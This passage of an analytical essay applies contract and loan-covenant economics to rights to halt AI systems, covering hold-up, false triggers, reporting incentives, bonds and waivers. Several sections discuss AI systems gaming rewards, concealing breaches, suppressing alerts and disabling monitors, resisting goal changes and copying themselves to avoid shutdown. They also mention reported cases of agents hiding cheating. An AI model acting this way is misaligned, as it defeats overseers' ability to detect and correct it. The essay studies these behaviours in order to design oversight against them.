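Paying the deployer in advance is a poor substitute. Suppose the developer keeps its unconditional right but offers 2 at signing. The deployer would end up with 0.5 if it invested and the full 2 if it did nothing. The payment works only if the developer can prove whether the deployer has invested, and much of that investment, such as teaching dispatchers to supervise an agent, is hard to verify.

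### How believable the threat is

If the developer carries out its threat to switch the system off during normal running, it loses its own 1. In Grossman and Hart's model, the party in control does whatever suits it best if talks fail. The developer would therefore keep the system on, so its threat would not be credible and the deployer would keep its 10. The equal split depends on a different assumption, that the system stays off while the parties bargain. The deployer then loses ten times as much as the developer for each day of delay.

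That assumption is realistic when a supplier can suspend service at once and the customer has to wait weeks for a hearing, as can happen under suppliers' standard terms. Faster dispute resolution would therefore reduce hold-up even if the right to suspend stayed the same.

Competition reduces it too. Suppose the deployer could switch to another developer's model after a halt and still earn $x$. In an equal split of the remaining gain, it would now receive

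$$x+\frac{11-x}{2}=5.5+\frac{x}{2},$$

which exceeds its investment of 7 if $x$ is greater than 3. A deployer that could save a little under a third of its normal earnings by switching would therefore invest even if the developer had an unconditional right.

This may help explain why so many businesses accept broad suspension clauses. A company that uses a general-purpose model to summarise emails can replace it within days, but a freight company that has rebuilt its dispatching around one vendor's agent can't. Nor could the Pentagon easily replace Claude when it was the only large language model on its classified networks. The more a customer has to adapt to one system, the more it needs a clear limit on the supplier's right to suspend that system.

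### False triggers

A contingent right protects the deployer only if the trigger is reasonably accurate. Setting true breaches aside, suppose that the trigger goes off by mistake during normal running with probability $q$. The developer then has the right to halt a system that is working properly, and it can demand an equal split of the 11. The deployer's expected return is

$$(1-q)\times 10+q\times 5.5-7=3-4.5q.$$

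The deployer invests only if this is positive, which requires $q$ to be below two thirds.

The developer's expected return is $1+4.5q$, so every false trigger moves money from the deployer to the developer. A developer that drafts the clause therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a sensitive trigger, up to the point where the deployer would reject the deal. It might sincerely describe the sensitivity as caution, and the deployer would find it hard to prove otherwise.

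The daily check discussed earlier, with its 5% false-alarm rate, had a 78.5% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. If one false alarm let the developer reopen the price for the whole month, the deployer would expect to lose about 0.5 and wouldn't invest. With the stricter check, which kept the monthly risk of a false alarm to 5%, the deployer would expect to gain about 2.8.

A developer that can't tell a trigger is false might also halt the system instead of bargaining. The deployer then gets nothing, so its expected return falls to $3-10q$ and it invests only if $q$ is below 30%. An honest but poorly informed holder can therefore discourage investment more than an opportunistic one, because the opportunist keeps the system running.

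### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI, mainly to the relationship between people and an AI system and less to relationships between companies. The reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions during training, is the counterpart of a contract. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's boat-racing system, which earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle the targets indefinitely without finishing the race.

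They argue that reward functions are usually flawed for the same reasons that contracts have gaps, not because of simple mistakes. Designers, like lawyers, can't think of everything, find that further detail costs too much, and don't know how to express some of what they want in a usable form. Designers should therefore plan for reward functions that will always be incomplete.

People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later somebody puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also leaves out the vase walks around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem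 will need AI systems that can consult outside norms in a similar way.

Until systems can do this reliably, the deployer needs either a longer list of limits or more authority over what the list omits. A temporary dispatcher would know not to browse the payroll even if nobody had mentioned it, but the freight company can't assume that its agent would.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the right to decide and effective control. In that theory, a subordinate has less reason to gather information if the superior is well informed and likely to overrule him, so a superior may get better work by deliberately knowing less. This may suit a manager who wants her staff to propose projects, but not the holder of a safety right, who needs information to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the problem as a trade-off between meaningful human oversight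 and the system's performance.

### Platforms, users and certified agents

A more recent model deals with companies that can lock agents out. When the freight company's agent logs in to a booking platform, it uses an account that the company's dispatchers may already use by hand. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether the platform or the account holder should decide if an agent may operate such an account. Their examples include a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents, and one about an AI assistant, Doubao, inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat.

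The model has a user, a company that provides the agent, and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the profits, which they divide by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution across every order in which the three could join the project. If the platform can block the agent, the user and the provider can earn nothing together without its consent. If the user has a protected right to use an agent, the two could earn some amount $v$ without that consent. The user's and the provider's shares then each rise by $v/6$ and the platform's falls by $v/3$, so the user and the provider have more reason to invest.

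However, a provider that nobody can block has too little reason to make its agent safe, because it receives only a third of the benefit of reducing the risk. The platform and the user share the rest. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification, under which the user decides whether to use the agent unless its expected harm is above a published limit, in which case the platform may refuse it.

A simulation compares the arrangements, using parameters chosen for illustration and not estimated from any real dispute. Under these parameters, the ideal level of investment by the provider is 1.89.

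| Who controls access | Provider's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| The user if the agent is certified, otherwise the platform | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Moving control from the platform to the user recovers only two percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from the standard, which makes the provider invest much more before it gets access. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they use a single number for the provider's investment in both usefulness and safety, so the simulation can't show whether usefulness or safety produced the gain.

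There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. For the ideal case, Zhang and Xu report an output of 12.39 and welfare of 10.90, but their formula subtracts the risk and the investment costs from output, which gives welfare of only about 6.5. It is also doubtful that the provider would certify. With the reported investments, their payoff formula gives the provider about 1.1 if it certifies and 1.3 if it doesn't, even when certification is free. The provider would need a further incentive, such as a subsidy or a lower access fee, both of which Zhang and Xu suggest for cases where certification isn't worthwhile for the provider.

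The level of the standard also matters. In the simulation, certification beats both alternatives only when the limit on expected harm is between 0.022 and 0.047, because a looser limit leaves too much risk and a tighter one costs too much to meet. For comparison, a provider that invests nothing poses a risk of 0.15. Tests also produce errors, so Zhang and Xu want appeals for safe agents that fail and continued monitoring of agents that pass.

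When nobody can tell whether an agent is safe, a platform that requires certification may refuse it until the provider has shown that it is. Under a breach clause, the same agent runs until somebody shows that it has crossed a limit. Certification therefore suits uses in which a single failure would be intolerable, while a breach clause suits those in which the holder can stop the system before the harm becomes serious.

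### Harm to outsiders

Aghion and Bolton look for the arrangement that is best for the two parties to the contract, but in the worked example, most of the harm after a breach falls on people outside the contract. Suppose a breach happens 10% of the time, the trigger is perfectly accurate and nobody renegotiates after a breach. The table shows each side's expected gain after the deployer's investment of 7.

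| Who can halt the system | Deployer | Developer | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer | 2.8 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| The developer, at any time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer, after a breach | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

The second row contains only zeros because the deployer doesn't invest. The contingent right is best for everyone together, but the two companies gain 3.5 between them if the deployer alone can halt the system and only 2.9 with the contingent right. The deployer could compensate the developer for dropping the safety clause, and both would be better off. Two well-informed, self-interested companies would therefore leave it out.

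Liability can change this. After a breach, the companies together gain 6 by continuing, while outsiders lose 14. If the companies had to pay outsiders more than 6 of that 14, or about 43%, continuing would no longer be worthwhile for them. This works only if outsiders can discover the harm, prove who caused it and collect the money. A small vendor would still have too little reason to halt if it might cause a loss larger than everything it owns.

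Another solution is to give the right to a supervisor that acts for outsiders. The supervisor would halt the system after a breach. But it would also lose nothing by halting the system during normal running, while the deployer would lose 10. The deployer therefore needs an agreed trigger to protect it from an overcautious supervisor as well as from a developer that wants a better price.

### Unknown probabilities

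The economic models assume that the parties know a great deal. In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers know each other's payoffs with certainty. Grossman and Hart anticipate the objection that people who can't describe a future decision may not know what it will be worth. They respond by imagining many possible situations that each call for a different service, where the services are equally valuable once somebody has identified the right one. This is plausible for extra print runs, but much less so for an AI model that turns out to have an unexpected ability to break into computers, because the parties may not know how likely this is or how much harm it could do.

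The best choice of holder can depend on these unknown numbers. Suppose the developer halts the system for the whole period after every trigger, because it can't distinguish real breaches from false alarms. In the worked example, a correct halt saves 8 and a mistaken one costs 11. Halting is worthwhile for everyone together only if the trigger is right more than

$$\frac{11}{8+11}\approx 58\%$$

of the time. An alarm that a reviewer had confirmed was real 62% of the time in the earlier calculation, which assumed 100 breaches in every million sessions. At the rate suggested by Anthropic's scan of its transcripts, about 28 per million, a confirmed alarm would be real only about 31% of the time. The same clause would then do more harm than good, and the parties might not learn which rate was correct until the system had been running for years.

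This uncertainty strengthens the case for requiring less evidence for a short pause than for a long halt. The parties can also agree to review the trigger after the first few months of operation, when they have their own figures for alarms and breaches. But experience is little help in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, because a year without one is almost equally likely whether the annual chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

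### When the system itself acts strategically

Unlike a printing press, an AI system may behave differently depending on who owns it or whether anyone is watching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people want, so that it may earn a high reward at their expense. The boat-racing system is an example. They call a system strongly strategic if it can also rewrite its rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they wrote that nobody knew whether or how such systems would develop, and they described their own ideas about them as speculative.

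A strategic system can undermine contingent control by affecting the signal that triggers it. In the worked example with a 10% chance of a breach, the contingent right produces 0.8 more in total value than leaving the deployer in control. If the system concealed half of its breaches, that advantage would fall to 0.4, while the loss from false triggers would stay the same. Concealment is a practical concern, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator before the Hugging Face attack.

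People may also want to change a system's goals after discovering that the original ones were wrong. A human contractor who had to accept new terms would ask for money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strongly strategic system might likewise need to be "bought out" with a new reward that gives it no reason to resist the change. The original reward would set the terms of this bargain, as the first contract does when two companies renegotiate. A system that predicted the change might also make itself harder to replace beforehand.

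They suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could show how well its goals match people's, because a badly aligned system loses more when it is overruled. But a system could ask often about harmless decisions and never about dangerous ones. Anyone using these requests as evidence would have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often it asks.

Moving the right from the deployer to the developer doesn't help if the developer can't stop the system, for example because it has copied itself to another server. The best holder may therefore be the party that can cut off the system's access from outside, even if its financial interests align slightly less well with everyone else's.

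## How the right changes behaviour before a breach

A right to halt an AI system is less useful if the system hides its breaches or a company doesn't look for them. Suppose the freight company may suspend its booking agent whenever the agent opens an unauthorised database. Each discovered breach costs the vendor revenue, which gives the vendor a reason to make the agent safer but also a reason to make its breaches harder to detect.

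A vendor can often avoid establishing that a breach occurred without doing anything that looks like fraud. It might postpone a monitor that would read every session, delete logs after a week because storage is expensive, or accept an engineer's doubtful judgement that an alert was minor. Before signing, it can also propose a trigger that will never be met, such as "a critical incident confirmed by the vendor's review committee". The customer can check for this by asking how often the trigger would have been met over the past year. If the vendor had several known incidents in that time and none would have met the trigger, the right gives the customer very little protection.

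### The useful effect

The threat of losing control can also improve how a company is run. The best evidence comes from loan covenants, which also make control depend on a trigger. Spyridopoulos's *Tough Love* found that stricter covenants raised profitability and lowered operating costs, but only in poorly governed firms, such as those with an insider-dominated board or no large shareholder. Lenders may be stricter with borrowers that already worry them, so the paper used instrumental variables to isolate differences in strictness unrelated to the borrower's own performance.

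If AI companies respond similarly, a right to halt would do the most good at a developer whose own board provides little oversight. Such a developer could also conceal a breach more easily than most. Whether it takes more care to prevent breaches or conceals them depends partly on what it would lose by reporting one.

### When reporting pays

In the earlier worked example, the deployer earned 8 by continuing after a breach and nothing if the system halted. A halt therefore costs it $L = 8$. Suppose only the deployer has noticed the breach, and it must decide whether to tell the holder of the right. If it reports, it loses $L$. If it conceals the breach, somebody else finds out with probability $d$, and the deployer then loses $L$ plus an added penalty $F$ for the concealment. Reporting pays when

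$$L \le d(L+F), \quad\text{or}\quad F \ge \frac{L(1-d)}{d}.$$

With a 25% chance of discovery, $F$ must be at least 24, three times the cost of the halt. A small vendor may not have that much money, and an ordinary liability cap could stop the customer from collecting it.

A milder response to self-reported breaches reduces the penalty needed. If a report brings only a restriction costing $r$, while a concealed breach still brings a full halt, the condition becomes

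$$F \ge \frac{r}{d} - L.$$

With $r = 2$, the right-hand side is zero, so the contract needs no added penalty. But the deployer is then indifferent, so a careful drafter would still include a small penalty.

These figures assume a fixed $d$, but a company that keeps its own logs can lower it by deleting them early. If that halves the chance of discovery to 12.5%, the penalty needed rises from 24 to 56 under the full halt, and from zero to 8 under the milder response.

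A heavy penalty for concealment can also discourage a deployer from looking for breaches. Suppose outsiders find a quarter of all breaches whether or not the deployer monitors its system, and the penalty applies only if the deployer knew. With $F = 24$, a deployer that monitors expects to lose 8 per breach. One that doesn't monitor avoids the penalty because it doesn't know about the breach, so it expects to lose only $0.25 \times 8 = 2$. The contract therefore needs a separate duty to monitor, with its own consequences for failing to do so.

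### Leniency and care

Leniency could make a company less careful, since it has less reason to prevent a loss of 2 than a loss of 8. Whether it does depends on what the company would have done without leniency.

| What follows a breach | Does the deployer report it? | Expected cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, no added penalty for concealment | No | 2 |
| Full halt, added penalty of 24 | Yes | 8 |
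| Restriction after a report, full halt after concealment | Yes | 2 |

Suppose a precaution costs 0.5 and cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. It reduces the deployer's expected loss by 0.8 if a breach costs 8, but by only 0.2 if a breach costs 2. So the deployer would pay for the precaution only under the contract with the larger penalty.

Leniency weakens care compared with that contract, but not compared with a full halt that has no added penalty. Under a full halt alone, the deployer conceals its breaches and so already expects to lose only 2. Leniency then gets the holder a report without making the deployer any less careful. If the customer can collect a moderate penalty of 8, concealment costs the deployer 4 on average, so the contract can impose a loss of nearly 4 for a reported breach without discouraging reports. It might combine the restriction, which costs the deployer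 2, with a payment of 1.5.

In the United States, pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation to a system run by NASA can avoid a fine or suspension, unless they have a recent record of violations. An AI contract could similarly reserve the milder response for a first breach that happened with all the agreed monitors running and that the company reported within a day.

A contract can promise leniency only from the parties who sign it, so others can still use a company's disclosures against it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, according to Los Angeles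 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the problem, and that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. Publishing those reports may have made the state's case easier to write. But withholding them would not necessarily have been safer, because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency.

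### Accounts near a covenant threshold

Borrowers face a similar temptation when their accounts approach a limit that would give the lender more power. They can influence the figures through accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. Accruals require judgement, for example about how many customers will never pay.

DeFond and Jiambalvo (1994), in *Debt covenant violation and manipulation of accruals*, examined 94 firms that had disclosed covenant violations. They estimated each firm's normal accruals and found that actual accruals were unusually high in the year before the violation, which made profits look better. This fits with managers trying to avoid the violation. However, a struggling firm can also have unusual accruals because unpaid bills and unsold stock pile up. The sample also leaves out firms whose accounting kept them within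 the limit.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, dealt with the missing firms by using Dealscan, a large database of private loans. They measured how far each borrower's figures were from its limit and found unusually many borrowers just inside the limit and unusually few just outside it. If nobody managed the figures, the two groups should be about the same size.

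Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, reproduced the result and found it again in data from 2000 to 2019, though it was sensitive to the width of the histogram's bars. They did not find it for the most common financial covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA, a measure of earnings. They suggest that borrowers' incentives and ability to avoid a violation differ between covenants. In an AI contract, the choice of measure may therefore matter as much as the penalty for missing it.

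Managers can also change what the firm does, for example by cutting its research budget to raise this quarter's profit. Butt, Chamberlain and Sarkar (2016), in *Accruals and real earnings management*, found evidence of both this and accounting manipulation in the quarters around a violation. An AI vendor that relabels an alert is doing something similar to an accounting adjustment. Moving risky jobs to a server that the contract doesn't cover is more like cutting research, and it is harder to catch because every record on the monitored server remains accurate.

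The borrowers' incentives resemble those in the reporting condition. *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* compares violators with firms that faced a similar risk of violation but avoided one. It found that violations were costly for shareholders, because lenders seemed to use their control to protect repayment at the shareholders' expense. It found only limited evidence that managing accruals imposed significant costs. Managers could therefore try to avoid a violation at fairly low cost.

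The analogy works best for AI triggers that depend on a count or a score. An agent either opens the payroll database or doesn't, but a hospital's supplier might prefer to find 17 errors in a week when the contract's trigger is 18. If the supplier did the counting, many weeks with 17 errors and hardly any with 18 would be suspicious. But one contract would provide too little data to prove manipulation. At a true error rate of 8% in weekly samples of 200, a year of honest counts would contain about five weeks with 17 errors and four or five with 18. An evaluator with figures from many hospitals could run a much better test.

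### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside investigators need staff who will explain the records and point out what is missing. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 raised doubts about how freely staff could do this. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had worked on preserving people's ability to monitor models' reasoning, and Jasmine Wang had signed a call to slow AI development.

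*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models when its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had helped METR analyse the logs. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI dismissed all three a week after it examined the phones.

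The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a monitoring proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

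OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it claimed it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

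The public evidence isn't enough to show which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish for legal reasons, and the researchers may not have told the whole story. But the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid any similar-looking contact with evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This report is second-hand, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could test it.

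Clearer rules would help whichever account is true. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. thezvi called those rules "a key early test" in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what the researchers wanted, because the company has said employees should share information except in stated categories, such as model architecture.

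Architecture is an exception, though, because it can determine whether monitoring works. OpenAI's researchers used the models' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The dismissed researchers had warned against new designs that would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A developer might adopt such a design only to improve performance and still make breaches harder to find. A contract can keep the design secret but require the developer to tell the evaluator when a monitor will lose access to a model's written reasoning.

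### Logs, protected reports and random checks

A duty to keep logs works only if the contract specifies what the company must record, how long it must keep the records, and who receives a copy. If missing logs also trigger a halt, the company can't avoid one simply by switching off the monitor. But a log that looks complete can still omit an event, especially if the agent can suppress its own alerts. To check for omissions, the evaluator could plant harmless test breaches without warning and count how many the company reports. If it plants 20 and receives 12 reports, the monitors or the people reading them missed eight.

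Employees also need a safe way to disagree with a classification. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decision records to include which incidents a company classed as minor, and want an outside supervisor to keep the names of those who objected. They compare this protection with a rule at Toyota that lets any worker pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. In a team of four, managers could often still guess who objected, so the contract could also require an independent person to review any dismissal of an employee who had reported a breach or worked with the evaluator. The company should still be able to immediately remove access from someone it suspects of leaking secrets.

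Some information may be more useful if the customer promises not to use it as grounds for a halt. Tian shows in theory that better monitoring gives the designer of a mechanism more options, but full disclosure is not always the best policy because how the designer uses evidence can change hidden behaviour. This suggests that a contract should protect near misses, such as an agent's blocked attempt to open the payroll. The vendor would report them so that both sides could repair the weakness, and the customer couldn't suspend the agent for the attempt alone. The protection should exclude repeated attempts, or the vendor could describe a serious pattern as a series of near misses.

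Random checks raise the chance of discovery. Suppose an evaluator re-examines a fifth of the incidents that a company has classed as minor, and recognises 80% of the real breaches among them. If the company had logged every concealed breach as minor, the chance of discovery would rise from 25% to

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 37\%,$$

and the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from 24 to about 13.6. Checking ordinary sessions at random would achieve much less. At 100 breaches per million sessions, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain one breach in every ten samples on average.

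None of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November fills this role. thezvi points out that none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, although METR had asked to analyse internal incidents. Such an analysis could show, for example, whether the company was right to call an incident minor.

### Posted bonds and capped liability

A penalty has little effect on a company that can't pay it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that a deployer deposit a bond before its agent runs and forfeit it if the agent causes verified harm. The bond is part of a theoretical scheme in which affected people pledge money for or against letting the agent operate. If support is broad enough, the computer chips receive a licence to run the agent for a limited period.

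The scheme also caps the deployer's liability at the amount of the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but not when it goes outside them. Hardware must confirm facts such as which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed in its sandbox. The cap applies only to conduct that this evidence confirms, so the deployer has a strong reason to keep the monitoring on.

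However, a bond forfeited after every harmful breach makes reporting less attractive. Suppose the deployer loses a bond of 8 on top of the 8 that a halt costs. Reporting now costs 16, and with a 25% chance of discovery, the added penalty for concealment must rise from 24 to 48. In *Resourced Authority*, forfeiture depends on the verified harm, not on who reported it. A contract could instead take the bond only after concealment and impose the restriction costing 2 after a prompt report. Concealment would then cost 4 on average, twice as much as reporting.

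A cap can also leave the deployer with too little reason to take care. In the earlier example, continuing after a breach cost outsiders 14. Suppose the bond is only 5, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. The precaution would prevent an expected harm of 1.4 but save the deployer at most 0.5, so the deployer wouldn't buy it. A bond of 14 would fix this if someone always verified the harm, but it would tie up much more money. A contract between two companies also can't cap what they owe to outsiders, so capping those claims would need a law.

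Hardware can't determine whether an agent's actions caused harm. Chandra and colleagues leave this to an audit or a court-like process, with time to challenge the finding and a right of appeal. They acknowledge that the accountability part of their design fails without a trusted verifier. They want a halt to be a pause for review, not an instant shutdown. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which fixed safety limits must take priority.

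Compensation would also fail to reach some of the people who need it, because only those who had pledged money against the agent could receive a share of the forfeited bond. A driver whose payroll record leaked would get nothing from the bond if he had never heard of the agent.

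## Bargaining after a breach: payment, waiver and pressure to continue

Reporting a breach does little good if the holder of the right to halt then accepts payment to ignore it. In the worked example, if the system continues after a breach, the deployer gains 8, the developer loses 2 and outsiders lose 14, while a halt leaves everyone at zero. If the developer holds the right to halt, it will accept any payment above 2, and the deployer will pay anything below 8. Any payment in that range leaves both companies better off than a halt, so they have an incentive to agree on one.

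### Selling a waiver

If the companies split their joint gain of 6 equally, the deployer pays 5 for the waiver and each company ends up with 3. Neither has lied, broken the contract or misjudged the danger, but outsiders lose 14, leaving a net loss of 8.

If breaches happen 10% of the time, the expected total is 9.1, or 2.1 after subtracting the deployer's investment of 7. Both figures would be the same if the developer had no right to halt. The safety clause moves 0.5 from the deployer to the developer without protecting anyone else.

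The sale also changes the companies' incentives before a breach. A breach now cuts the deployer's earnings from 10 to 3, so the deployer has good reason to take care. But the developer earns 1 in normal running and 3 after a breach, so it would profit from a breach even though it trains the model and probably knows most about preventing one.

A holder liable for all of the outsiders' loss would refuse the deal, because continuing would cost it 16 (its own 2 plus their 14) and the deployer can't offer more than 8. As in the earlier liability calculation, bearing a little over 43% of the outsiders' loss would be enough to make it refuse. The outsiders would gain 14 from a halt, so they could in principle outbid the deployer, but the drivers whose payroll records are at risk don't know that anyone is negotiating.

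A ban on cash payments wouldn't stop such deals, because the deployer could instead place a larger order next quarter, renew its contract early or drop an unrelated claim.

### Limits on waivers

The simplest remedy is a right that its holder can't waive. However, two companies that want a deal can amend their contract, including the clause that forbids waivers. A ban on waivers is therefore reliable only if a third party must agree to any amendment, or if the law imposes the halt, as the EU's AI Act will when it requires deployers to suspend a system.

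A strict ban also forces the holder to halt a healthy system after a false alarm. Suppose 40 of every 100 triggers are real breaches. In the worked example, halting after a real breach saves 8 in total, and halting a healthy system costs 11. The table compares a ban, free sale, and a rule requiring an independent third party to consent to each waiver. It assumes that the companies always agree on a price when free to do so, and that the third party judges 80% of cases correctly.

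| Rule | Real breaches halted | False alarms halted | Value compared with never halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder may sell waivers | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| Nobody may waive | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | −340 |
| A third party must consent | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | +124 |

With these numbers, a third party does more good than harm if it is right more than about 67% of the time. If four triggers in five were real, the ban would be worth 420 and the third party's consent 468, so the advantage of judgement over a fixed rule shrinks as the trigger becomes more accurate. The calculation also leaves out the time a review takes. If the system keeps running during the review, the damage may be done before the third party refuses the waiver.

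The third party has to be someone the companies can't pay. The companies together gain 6 from a waiver, so they could offer a reviewer anything less than 6 in fees or future work and still profit. A reviewer personally liable for the outsiders' entire loss would refuse, but few people would accept the job on those terms. It is more realistic to pay the reviewer a fixed amount from an independent fund and ban them from later work for either company.

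Publishing waivers is cheaper than either of the other remedies. The notice would state the breach, the reason for the waiver, and anything of value that the holder received. Publication prevents a sale only if the companies expect to lose more from the publicity, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers, than the 6 they gain. A well-known developer might expect that, but a small vendor with no public reputation probably wouldn't.

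Published waivers are still useful after the event. An insurer that sees that nineteen out of twenty breaches were waived can raise its premiums, and an injured outsider can find out who let the system continue. The published notice may have to omit details of any unrepaired weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for decision records: the public learns that a record exists and what happened, while the supervisor keeps the evidence.

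For most contracts, the best combination seems to be a short automatic pause, followed by third-party consent, and publication of every waiver. The pause prevents the companies from finishing the harmful activity while they negotiate, and publication lets others check whether the third party ever refuses.

### Refusing a restart

A holder can also abuse its right by keeping a repaired system switched off. If the developer in the worked example must approve the restart, it can demand the same equal split as in the earlier hold-up case. The deployer would then pay 4.5 for permission to use a system that is now safe.

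A customer can do the same to its vendor. Suppose the freight company's vendor has repaired the booking agent, but the company withholds its approval until the vendor agrees to a lower fee. With the earlier figures, delay costs the vendor \$1,500 a day but the company only \$500, so the company can probably hold out longer.

A time limit reduces what the company can extract from the vendor. If the company could delay the restart for 60 days, the vendor would lose \$90,000 and might pay almost that much to avoid the delay. If full service must resume three days after the agent passes its tests, the vendor would lose only \$4,500 and would have no reason to pay more than that.

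A time limit works only if someone other than the customer decides whether the agent has passed. Otherwise the customer could add a new test just before the limit expires. An objection should therefore name a test that the agent failed, and an outside tester should rule on it within a few days. The parties could give the tester a sealed set of tests when they sign the contract, so that the customer can't invent harder tests after a breach and the vendor can't train the agent to pass the sealed ones.

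The repair may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to include in the fixed tests, and the holder would then have to accept a system it had good reason to fear. To prevent this, the contract could allow the holder one further objection based on new evidence, provided the tester agrees that the evidence is new and serious. Allowing only one stops the holder from objecting indefinitely.

A competitor is harder to bargain with because it may not want a payment. If the developer sells its own booking agent and can veto a restart of the vendor's, it gains more of the vendor's customers each day the halt continues. It may refuse any price the vendor can afford, and even a three-day delay could be profitable if it happens often. The developer should therefore have no vote on restarting a competing product. The contract could also make a veto holder pay the other side's daily losses if the tester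 finds that its objection had no reasonable basis. That standard is deliberately lenient, because a holder that had to pay whenever it was wrong would stay silent about genuine doubts.

### What lenders do after a violation

Loan covenants provide the best evidence of how holders use a right like this. When a borrower breaks a financial covenant, the lender can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and cancel any unused credit. Violations are common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined the filings of American nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10% and 20% reported a violation each year.

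Lenders rarely demand their money back after a borrower breaches a loan agreement. *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) takes its best breakdown of lenders' responses from a random sample of 500 companies that had gone at least a year without an earlier violation.

| What the borrower reported | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| A waiver, with no other action by the lender | 63% |
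| Some action by the lender | 32% |
| Termination of the loan agreement within two quarters | 4% |

Lenders most often reduced the amount the company could borrow, which they did in 24% of all cases. They raised the interest rate in 15% and demanded more collateral in 7%, and sometimes combined these measures. The true figures may be higher, because American rules don't require companies to disclose the exact terms of a waiver. Some of the 63% may have made concessions they didn't mention.

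A brief announcement that lenders have waived a breach can leave out the tougher terms they imposed in return. Digital Generation Systems exceeded its permitted level of debt in September 2005, and its lenders waived the violation in November. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in an earlier version of *Creditor Control Rights*, found the terms in the amended loan agreement. The lenders cut the company's credit line from \$15 million to \$4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved the amount it could spend on equipment and buildings, and tightened limits on dividends. They also began checking its spending every quarter instead of every year. The company had strong cash flows the following year.

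Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found that borrowers' capital investment falls sharply after a violation, mainly at companies where lenders have more reason to worry about managers' motives or about managers knowing things that lenders don't. Roberts and Sufi found that net borrowing falls from 0.8% of assets a quarter in the year before a violation to −0.25% two quarters after it. The decline lasts more than two years and is larger at companies without a credit rating, which probably have fewer other places to borrow.

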